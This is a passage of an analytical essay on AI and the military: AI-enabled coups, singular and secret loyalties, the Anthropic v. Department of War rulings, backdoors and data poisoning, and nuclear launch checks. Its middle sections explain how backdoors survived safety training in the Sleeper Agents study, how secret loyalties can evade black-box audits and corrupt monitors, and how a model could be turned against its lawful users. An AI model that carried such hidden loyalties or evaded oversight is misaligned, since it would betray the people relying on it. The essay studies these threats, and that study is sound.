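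One person's refusal seldom stops anything. Refusal worked in Moscow because the plotters had few other units they could trust with the job, and in Seoul because a few hours' delay was enough for a vote. Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. They have often obeyed when they could have refused, which limits what is lost by replacing them.

### The argument about coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar built a warning about AI on this history in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

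1. Rulers need many people's cooperation, both to seize power and to keep it.
2. That need restrains rulers, because people can refuse.
3. Advanced AI can replace those people.
4. A leader can have the AI made loyal to him alone.
5. So a small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy.

They name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one leader over the law and institutions. The second is secret loyalty, where a system is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its lawful users. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, hacking and planning. Either kind of loyalty matters most once AI works throughout the army and the government. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, because a small group might use it to design and build its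 own force in secret.

Few would dispute that rulers need cooperation, but it is less clear how much this need restrains them. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the rest of the army did not intervene.

### Five hundred people or ten

The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is that all of them will comply. Suppose, for illustration, that seizing a parliament takes 500 people, and that each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

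This assumes that one refusal ruins the plan, which was not true at My Lai. Suppose the plotters can lose up to 50 people and still succeed. On average five will refuse, and almost never as many as 50, so the plotters will nearly always succeed. If refusals were independent, large armies would hardly restrain anyone.

Soldiers don't decide independently whether to refuse, because they watch each other. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most join whoever they expect to win. A plotter's main task is to make success look inevitable. The plotter might capture the radio station and announce that the generals support him, or gather the generals, tell them everyone has already agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can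 win this way even if most of the others privately oppose the coup, as long as the opponents don't know how many they are.

The same mechanism can produce a mass refusal. Suppose that none of the 500 soldiers refuses on 97 occasions in 100, and a third of them refuse on the other three. The average rate of refusal is still 1%, but on those three occasions the plotters lose about 167 people at once and the plan collapses. Most of the protection comes from these rare mass refusals, which a crowd, a broadcast or a respected colonel can help bring about.

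Copies of one AI model are even less independent of one another than soldiers are. Given the same order in the same circumstances, they would tend to respond alike, so 500 copies are closer to one soldier than to 500. A crowd's appeals will not spread doubt through the force if the designers made the model obedient. If they made it refuse, the whole force stops at once, which no human army has reliably managed. Either way, the few people who determine how the model behaves now make the decision that hundreds of soldiers on the street used to make.

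### Singular loyalty

A singularly loyal system would look the same as a properly obedient one except when authorities conflict. Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to keep him in office. Soldiers who have sworn to uphold the constitution ought to refuse, and many would. A machine singularly loyal to the president would obey, even if the courts had ruled against him.

A country can end up with machines that could stage a coup even if nobody ordered them for that purpose. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president has government AI put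 his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts give way.

Obedient staff are useful even to a leader who isn't planning a coup, and a head of state who is formally the commander can make demanding obedience sound proper. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when laws, orders and morals conflict, and fewer people will insist on trying in a crisis. Davidson told AXRP that no one has ever expected a drone to check whether its instructions were legal. He thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

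According to Forethought, designers build today's military AI only to follow instructions and leave legal compliance to the human operators. If an army keeps that design but removes the operators, it loses the only part of the system that could refuse. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough.

### What weaker systems already allow

The premise that AI can replace the people is harder to satisfy. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other skills useful for seizing power, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar said this was far beyond existing systems but might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. AI has advanced quickly since then, especially at computer-based work.

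Less capable systems still need people, but fewer of them. In the American exercises with Maven, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that once needed more than 2,000. At the invented 1% refusal rate, there is an 82% chance that all 20 would comply and almost no chance that all 2,000 would. Aircrews and launch crews still have to act on the targets, though loitering munitions reduce their numbers too. All of this equipment also depends on fuel, spare parts and technicians, who can also refuse to work.

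These systems can't occupy a ministry, guard prisoners or make a city go to work the next morning, so they help a small group kill people more than they help it govern them. This seriously limits a plotter who starts with nothing, but matters less for a leader who already holds office. Forethought describes a route to autocracy that needs no military AI, in which software watches opponents and helps the government enforce the law selectively against them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, give the example of tax-collecting agents that pick the leader's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to do so. Human tax inspectors might have refused to target those opponents, or told a journalist.

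Davidson argues on AXRP that a leader might use a robot army even while nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, because he only has to believe that it will obey him. The leader's coup could succeed, and the machines might displace him later.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He considered perhaps two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might attempt one. The estimate reflects how worried he is, but it is too rough to use in other calculations.

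### Losing the soldiers gradually

The same loss could happen without anyone plotting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need those citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. This dependence is less visible than elections but may give citizens more control over the state, and it constrains dictators too.

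They describe two ways the police and the army restrain a government. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. It also improves surveillance, so a government might break up a protest before it grows large enough to matter. States would still have respectable reasons to automate, because their rivals are doing it, software is cheap, and machines don't take bribes or build power bases of their own.

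The earlier crude model suggests why nobody might object in time. Cutting the number of people from 500 to 400 raises the chance that all of them comply from 0.7% to 1.8%, which is too small a change to merit a debate in parliament. Cutting the same number of people later, from 110 to 10, raises the chance from 33% to 90%. By then the public would have accepted many similar cuts without noticing any harm.

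Kulveit and colleagues support their case with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a healthy democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were in place before the oil money. If that is the right lesson, countries should decide what their military AI may refuse to do before they automate the army.

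### Putting the law above the leader

The most direct remedy is to build the refusal into the machine. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government should obey their users only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their boss and break the law whenever it helps him. The proposal borrows from the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law whatever his employer wants (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

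O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan illustrate the difference with a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders Seal Team Six, a commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the commandos would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but no court can meaningfully punish a team of AI henchmen. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law.

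O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that banning AI in government would be wise, though it would be simpler. Citizens would miss out on better services, foreign rivals would keep using AI, and governments may need trustworthy AI to supervise AI that they don't trust. They ask which laws should bind an AI agent rather than whether to use one.

An agent designed to follow the law might do so only while testers are watching, or a secret phrase might make it stop. Many crimes also depend on intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out does not transfer easily to software. Participants at a conference on law-following AI also worried about perfect obedience to the law. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, people resent flawless enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. An army would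 not want a drone to stay grounded because of an error on a form.

Machines may find it easier to learn the law than to establish the facts. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's o3, already an old model, earned several A+ grades on law school exams. But before My Lai, officers told the soldiers that the villagers would have left for the market and that anyone still there would be the enemy. A machine that knew the law of war perfectly and believed that briefing might have opened fire. The soldiers could see women and children in front of them. A machine with good cameras could have seen them too, but its designers would have had to let it trust the cameras over the briefing. A leader who wants a law-following machine to attack protesters can tell it that they are armed foreign fighters, without changing what it knows about the law.

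### Who decides what is lawful

A machine in a crisis also needs an authority on the law, which it may have only minutes to consult. The government's lawyers are the obvious choice, since military lawyers already work under legal opinions written elsewhere in the executive branch. But if the machine must accept those opinions, a leader who appoints the lawyers can have his own orders declared legal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether American courts would let Congress impose a different rule, because the president has some authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

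Forethought finds a problem with each alternative. A machine could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but the author might have intentions no other reader could detect. It could defer to a court, but the judges could then stage a coup by ruling that they hold all the power. It could interpret the text for itself, but it might then act on a loophole nobody had anticipated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar lean towards having the machine predict what judges acting in good faith would decide. They admit that this is less well defined, and their firmest advice is to test the rules against an enormous number of strange cases.

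Some cases have no right answer to predict. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, points out that the United States came from an illegal rebellion, and Davidson wonders what a law-following army should do if California declared independence with wide public support. Human armies have left such questions open until they arise, but an automated army can't, because its designers build in some answer whether they mean to or not. Making the machines do nothing when in doubt doesn't solve this. Davidson calculates that if 10% of an automated army were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in any constitutional crisis, the 10% would win.

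Giving armed machines a short list of forbidden acts may work better than giving them a theory of the constitution. Designers could make them refuse to fire on unarmed crowds, seize a legislature or court, or stop a vote, no matter who gives the order or what legal opinion supports it. This roughly copies the rule that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The list would not stop a leader who stays just inside the law, but neither would most human soldiers.

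### Dividing up control

Buying from several suppliers helps against a dishonest supplier but not against singular loyalty. Davidson suggests on AXRP that one company's AI could steer a robot while another's has the power to shut it down, so that a hidden loyalty in one would not be enough. But a ministry that wants its machines to obey one man can put the same requirement in every contract.

Forethought would also limit how many autonomous weapons one person can direct. Officers could each command a small group, so that a general has to give orders through them, or using a large group could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. If an army divides 10,000 armed drones into groups of 1,000, it needs ten officers, and at the 1% refusal rate there is a 90% chance that all ten comply. With groups of 100, it needs a hundred officers, and the chance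 that all of them comply falls to 37%. But a coup may need only 1,000 drones, which ten of those hundred officers would command, and a leader who controls promotions can choose those ten.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The machines could fight abroad, and at home only against foreign invaders or other machines, leaving human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection. This seems the best of their proposals because it would do little to weaken the military in a foreign war, and it keeps people who can refuse orders in domestic conflicts, where refusal has mattered most. A government could still repeal the rule or call its opponents invaders, but journalists and legislators would find it much easier to notice an armed drone over the capital than a changed line in a machine's instructions.

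### When the machine is the one refusing

Any machine that can refuse an order is partly outside its commander's control. The Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly showed a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian transponder code, and a system that could withhold fire on that evidence might have kept the ship from shooting down the airliner. But if such a system mistook an incoming missile for an airliner, its refusal to fire could sink the ship. Commanders would learn about such errors in the middle of a battle, and an enemy would try to cause them.

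A force of machines that judged the legality of its own government would be far more dangerous, because it could wrongly conclude that an election was fraudulent and the new president a usurper. The danger depends largely on what the machines may do when they refuse an order. If they may only withhold their own action and report the order, people can still carry it out themselves, and a mistake causes a delay and perhaps the loss of a battle. If they may also use force against whoever gave the order, a mistake could itself amount to a coup. Human soldiers' duty to refuse is similarly limited, since they must disobey a criminal order but have no general right to overthrow the person who gave it.

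Forethought recommends an off-switch that people control remotely and that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment. But a president who held the switch alone could shut down the machines guarding the parliament. If any one of several officials could use it, a single traitor could disarm the country in wartime, and if all of them had to agree, they might agree too late. One compromise would let any of the officials halt the machines at home but require a majority to halt them at the front. The army would then probably need separate machines for the two jobs, because a leader could otherwise bring home the ones from the front.

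## Suppliers, hidden loyalties and intruders

Even if a government carefully divides control of the off-switches, it still depends on the people who make its AI. A company trains the model, decides when a new version will replace it and may own the computers that run it. Other people provide the data used to train the model and the images and messages it processes once deployed. Most of these people are outside the chain of command, and a commander may never learn what they have done. Some suppliers write their limits into a contract that the customer can read. But a supplier could also train a hidden purpose into its software, and an intruder could change the software without the supplier knowing.

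### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California sets out the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's terms were looser for defence users than for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

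These two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. A delivered Claude model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

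On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The clause could cover autonomous weapons, because American law doesn't forbid them and Directive 3000.09 lets the department field them after senior review. In disputed cases the department would rely on government lawyers to decide what is lawful, and Hegseth had already shown he was willing to replace them.

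He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that this ban had no legal basis. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close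 here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The 2010 law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 she ruled that the law covers covert acts, not a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

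The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. When the evidence showed it couldn't, the department argued that the company might "poison" a future version instead. Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would, and noted that many software suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

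One of her less noticed findings concerns an internal check, the risk assessment that the department's rules require from the under secretary for intelligence before it designates anyone. In this case Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided the assessment. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job. That may be so, but the decision should have gone through an official who had no stake in the negotiation and could say no, and it didn't.

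The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September by two votes to one. The case concerned a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. On those definitions, neither word requires a bad motive.

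On that reading, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found enough evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and Claude had declined tasks for government users more than once. One of those users, the public health agency CDC, was using the commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

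Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the department can't go on using models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes every new version. This is the government's best point, because a customer who needs regular updates depends on the supplier's future choices even if the supplier can't interfere with the current version. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions about regulation.

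Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and requires subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the legislative record also points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority described.

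The dissent seems stronger on the law's purpose. Nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse something, such as help with making nerve gas, so the majority's definition could cover nearly all of them. The secretary must still determine that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted a "clean break" on the ground that looking into each use of Claude would bring delay and expense, and that reasoning makes it easy to rule out milder measures.

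On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, though Lin set aside the designation under the older law.

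### An extra check or a private veto?

Supporters of Anthropic's position see a supplier's refusal as another check on military power. A group of Catholic theologians told the D.C. Circuit that autonomous weapons can't meet the moral conditions for acts of war, and that the company acted responsibly by declining to help with them. *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic* (2026) reads their brief as implying that a company can exercise conscience, as a soldier does when refusing an order. There is also a practical argument that the people who trained a model may know better than any general where it fails, and can say so before anyone relies on it.

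Hegseth answered that no supplier would "hold any veto power" over his department, and that unelected technology executives should not decide what the armed forces do. This argument deserves more respect than his language on social media earned it. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company that refuses to support autonomous weapons could later refuse to support the defence of an ally whose enemy is a good customer. Michael also said Anthropic had told officials they would have to telephone the company in real time for an exception to its limits, which would be absurd with a missile on the way. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

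A supplier's control is more intrusive when it can act while an operation is under way. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had no substitute at hand, so a private businessman in effect decided whether a country's attack could go ahead. A limit in a contract signed months earlier is much less intrusive, because the ministry knows about it and can plan around it. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

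The same features make the contract a weak check. Anthropic was independent of the commanders, but it had almost no information about what they did with Claude and no authority over any particular strike. It would probably have learned of a violation from a newspaper. Something like this happened to Microsoft. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

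So a stated limit does little to stop a determined ministry or restrict a legitimate one. The designation, however, punishes the refusal itself. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers if the measures returned, and billions of dollars in 2026. Other suppliers will have noticed, and a company with strong objections may now prefer to keep them out of the contract, even though the government would be better off knowing about them.

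### Secret loyalties

The Pentagon fears that a supplier might poison the next version of its model. AI researchers describe a similar threat, secret loyalty, in which a model secretly serves a person or group, called its principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives hostile states and executives at AI companies as examples of principals. A secretly loyal army, unlike a singularly loyal one, could look law-abiding to everybody, including the president.

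Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies a greater risk than officials or foreign agents, especially once they have replaced most of their staff with AI that obeys them. Today a chief executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model would need help from engineers, any of whom could expose the plan. With an obedient AI workforce, he could order the next generation of models to be loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors until some of them controlled weapons. Today's companies are not automated enough for this, but as in the argument about coups, the risk comes from losing the people who could refuse.

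Someone outside the company might also give a model a secret loyalty by tampering with its training data. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) classifies secret loyalties by two properties. Activation breadth is the range of conditions in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Action breadth is the extent to which the model chooses its own actions rather than following ones fixed in advance. A recognition program that overlooks one kind of truck whenever a certain marking is in view would be narrow on both. A planning assistant that works out for itself how to help its principal in any task would be broad on both.

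Narrow loyalties don't require a capable model, and testers are unlikely to find them by chance. Broad loyalties do require one, but they give people more chances to notice them. Human review is a poor defence in the truck example because the analyst never sees the truck.

### What the sleeper agents showed

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes hidden behaviour. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the year was its trigger. The team then applied the standard methods for correcting bad behaviour, including training on good examples and rewarding good answers.

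The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour and training the models against them made the problem worse, because the models learned to distinguish the real trigger from near misses. They then looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that it would arise by accident. The models also didn't serve anyone. They reacted to a date and didn't have to work out what a principal would want, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to loyalties. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that research on backdoors is a natural place to start but is not enough. The result still matters for armed forces, because it means that a ministry can't assume that extra training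 has removed any backdoor from a model of unknown origin.

Ordinary testing can miss a rare trigger. If one input in 100,000 contains it, testers who try 10,000 random inputs have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance. They would also have to recognise that the one bad answer was more than a routine mistake. The principal, however, knows the trigger and can use it on the day he needs it.

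### What auditors can find

Auditors have done better when they could look inside the model. Marks and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and did not find it.

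Researchers have since built secret loyalties on purpose to see who would detect them. The ICML paper reports that people can already train such loyalties into models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public. It also reports that these loyalties can evade "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. According to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon evaluates Claude in a similar way, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with a baseline and with human responses. This is a sensible way to check whether the model performs its tasks, but a poor way to detect a secret loyalty.

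This gives some support to the government's worry about future versions, but no particular reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause can plant a hidden loyalty in a model as easily as one that refuses, and a dishonest supplier would presumably sign whatever the customer asked for.

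*A research agenda for secret loyalties* explains why closer inspection may also fail. Models can sometimes detect tests. Researchers could search a model's internals for signs that it gives one person's interests special weight, but those signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person. A narrow loyalty may also leave fewer traces. Good monitoring during use could limit a disloyal model to small, subtle actions, but an attacker with access to the training process might also corrupt the monitor.

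The ICML paper also mentions a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This seems to be Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 searched for Musk's own posts when asked about subjects such as the war in Gaza. Users could see these searches, so the loyalty was hardly secret, and it may not have been deliberate, since xAI changed the model's instructions after users complained. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI that same month. The same habit would be harder to catch in a model that wrote intelligence summaries if the officer reading them saw only the finished text.

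No public evidence shows that anyone has planted a secret loyalty in a military system. Banerjee thinks that defenders have structural advantages, and some are easy to see. An attacker has to avoid detection by everyone who works on the model, and the planted behaviour has to survive later training. He also can't test it on the real system without risking discovery. Defenders can record every change to the data and the weights, and compare versions. To do this they need access to both, which a ministry that rents a model through an interface lacks, as did the team that failed.

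### Intruders

Intruders can do much of this without working for the supplier. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the open internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that a few hundred planted documents could install a simple backdoor, and that larger models needed no more of them than smaller ones. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the study did not show that the same method could steer an air strike. But the result undermines the assumption that a small amount of corrupt data will have no effect if there is enough clean data.

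An enemy can also deceive the model without tampering with it. Armies have always deceived each other, as the Allies did with inflatable tanks in the Second World War, but software makes different mistakes from people. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre recounts how marines defeated an experimental detection system by somersaulting towards it or creeping up under a cardboard box. A human sentry would have been suspicious of a moving box. Someone who watches the raw footage is therefore a strong safeguard against this kind of deception, but someone who sees only the software's labels will be deceived too. Language models have a further weakness, which is that they can treat text inside a captured document as an instruction rather than as evidence.

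A break-in gives the intruder more control, and it can begin at the supplier. In 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's program for managing computer networks. The American government attributed the operation to Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers, including several federal departments, had followed good practice and installed the updates, and the intruders then chose whose networks to explore.

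AI is likely to make break-ins easier. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and some extra starting access, and the network had no active defenders. Military networks have defenders, and the most sensitive ones have no connection to the internet, but military suppliers are often easier to reach.

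An intruder who wanted to misdirect a strike might not need to touch the AI. At Minab the reviewers relied on an old database entry that classified a school as a naval building. If someone had deliberately altered an entry like that, the software would have proposed the target and honest reviewers would have approved it. Investigators would at first have seen only a clerical error. They could distinguish tampering from a mistake only if changes to the database were logged somewhere the intruder couldn't edit.

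## Nuclear launch decisions

Governments guard nuclear weapons against intruders, accidents and disloyal officers more carefully than any other weapon, so human checks should be at least as reliable here as anywhere else. They built most of these safeguards long before modern AI. The American procedure is the best documented.

### From the satellite to the silo

The first layer is the warning sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. The US military checks whether the two agree, because a fault that causes a false alarm in an infrared camera is unlikely to cause one in a radar as well. Officers then assess whether the signal is a test, a space launch, a malfunction or an attack.

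If a warning looks like an attack, military officers bring the US president into an emergency conference. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. Detecting and assessing the attack and sending an order use up part of that time, so the president may have under ten minutes to decide. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase containing descriptions of the strike options. The president can consult advisers but doesn't need anyone's agreement.

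The next layer is authentication. The president reads a code from a card, and an officer in a command centre checks it to confirm that the caller is the president. The centre then sends a short coded message to the crews, who compare it with codes kept under lock. Technical locks stop the weapons from working without further codes, which the crews don't have until the order arrives.

Under the two-person rule, no one can carry out a critical step alone. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers must act together, and a second crew elsewhere normally has to do the same.

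### Genuine, but not necessarily wise

The two-person rule is very good at preventing unauthorized launches. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders. If officers decide independently, the chance that both members of a crew would do so is one in a million, and the chance that all four members of two crews would is one in a trillion. But all four are supposed to obey a genuine order, and the military selects and trains them to do so quickly. Adding more officers therefore makes a foolish order only slightly less likely to be carried out.

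In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer didn't need to know. This was harsh on Hering, but it had some logic. An officer in a bunker has no information about the crisis and no time to get any, and an enemy who expected American crews to debate their orders might doubt that the United States would retaliate.

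Only the president has the job of judging whether a launch is wise. Neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. Officers may refuse an illegal order, as Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told senators in 2017. He said he didn't know what would happen after a refusal. The right to refuse would be least useful after a false warning, because an order to answer an apparent attack would look like self-defence, whereas a general might see a sudden order to destroy a peaceful country as plainly criminal.

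The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary should have to certify that a launch order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal. For a first strike, where the president has time, this seems a small burden in return for a second opinion. It would be much harder to justify with missiles already in the air. Both officials also owe their jobs to the president, so they would be less independent than they appear.

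### Schlesinger's instruction

In August 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger apparently gave himself a veto over unusual orders from the White House. President Richard Nixon was about to lose office over the Watergate scandal, and people around him described him as drinking and despondent. Schlesinger reportedly told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that commanders should not act on such orders without checking with Schlesinger. In some accounts, they could also check with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state.

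The story rests on press reports and later recollections, and historians have found no written order. Accounts also differ on whether Schlesinger was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons or of troops that Nixon might use to stay in power.

His legal position was weak. Military orders normally passed from the president through the defence secretary, so he could argue that an order that skipped him was irregular. But his place in the chain of command required him to pass orders on and gave him no right to block them, and Kissinger had no place in it at all. One lawful remedy was the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. Getting that many people to agree, however, would be difficult within an afternoon, and there would be no realistic chance of doing it in ten minutes.

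It also isn't clear that the instruction would have worked, and it was never tested because Nixon never ordered a launch. The order would have gone to duty officers in a command centre, who may never have heard about the instruction. If they had, they would have had to choose between their procedures and a private request from the secretary.

In January 2021, after a crowd attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a more cautious step by reminding senior officers that the launch procedure included consulting him. He later told Congress that he was restating the existing rules and had claimed no power to stop the president. His reminder is easier to defend legally, but it would only have added a conversation before a launch.

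An informal check like Schlesinger's is only as good as the person who invents it. His instruction seems admirable because of whom he was restraining, but if a secretary gave the same instruction to keep control of the weapons after a lawful president dismissed him, it would be part of a coup. The public learns of such checks afterwards, if at all.

### What Petrov saw

The most famous human check in nuclear history worked at a lower level of command. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow when a siren sounded. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

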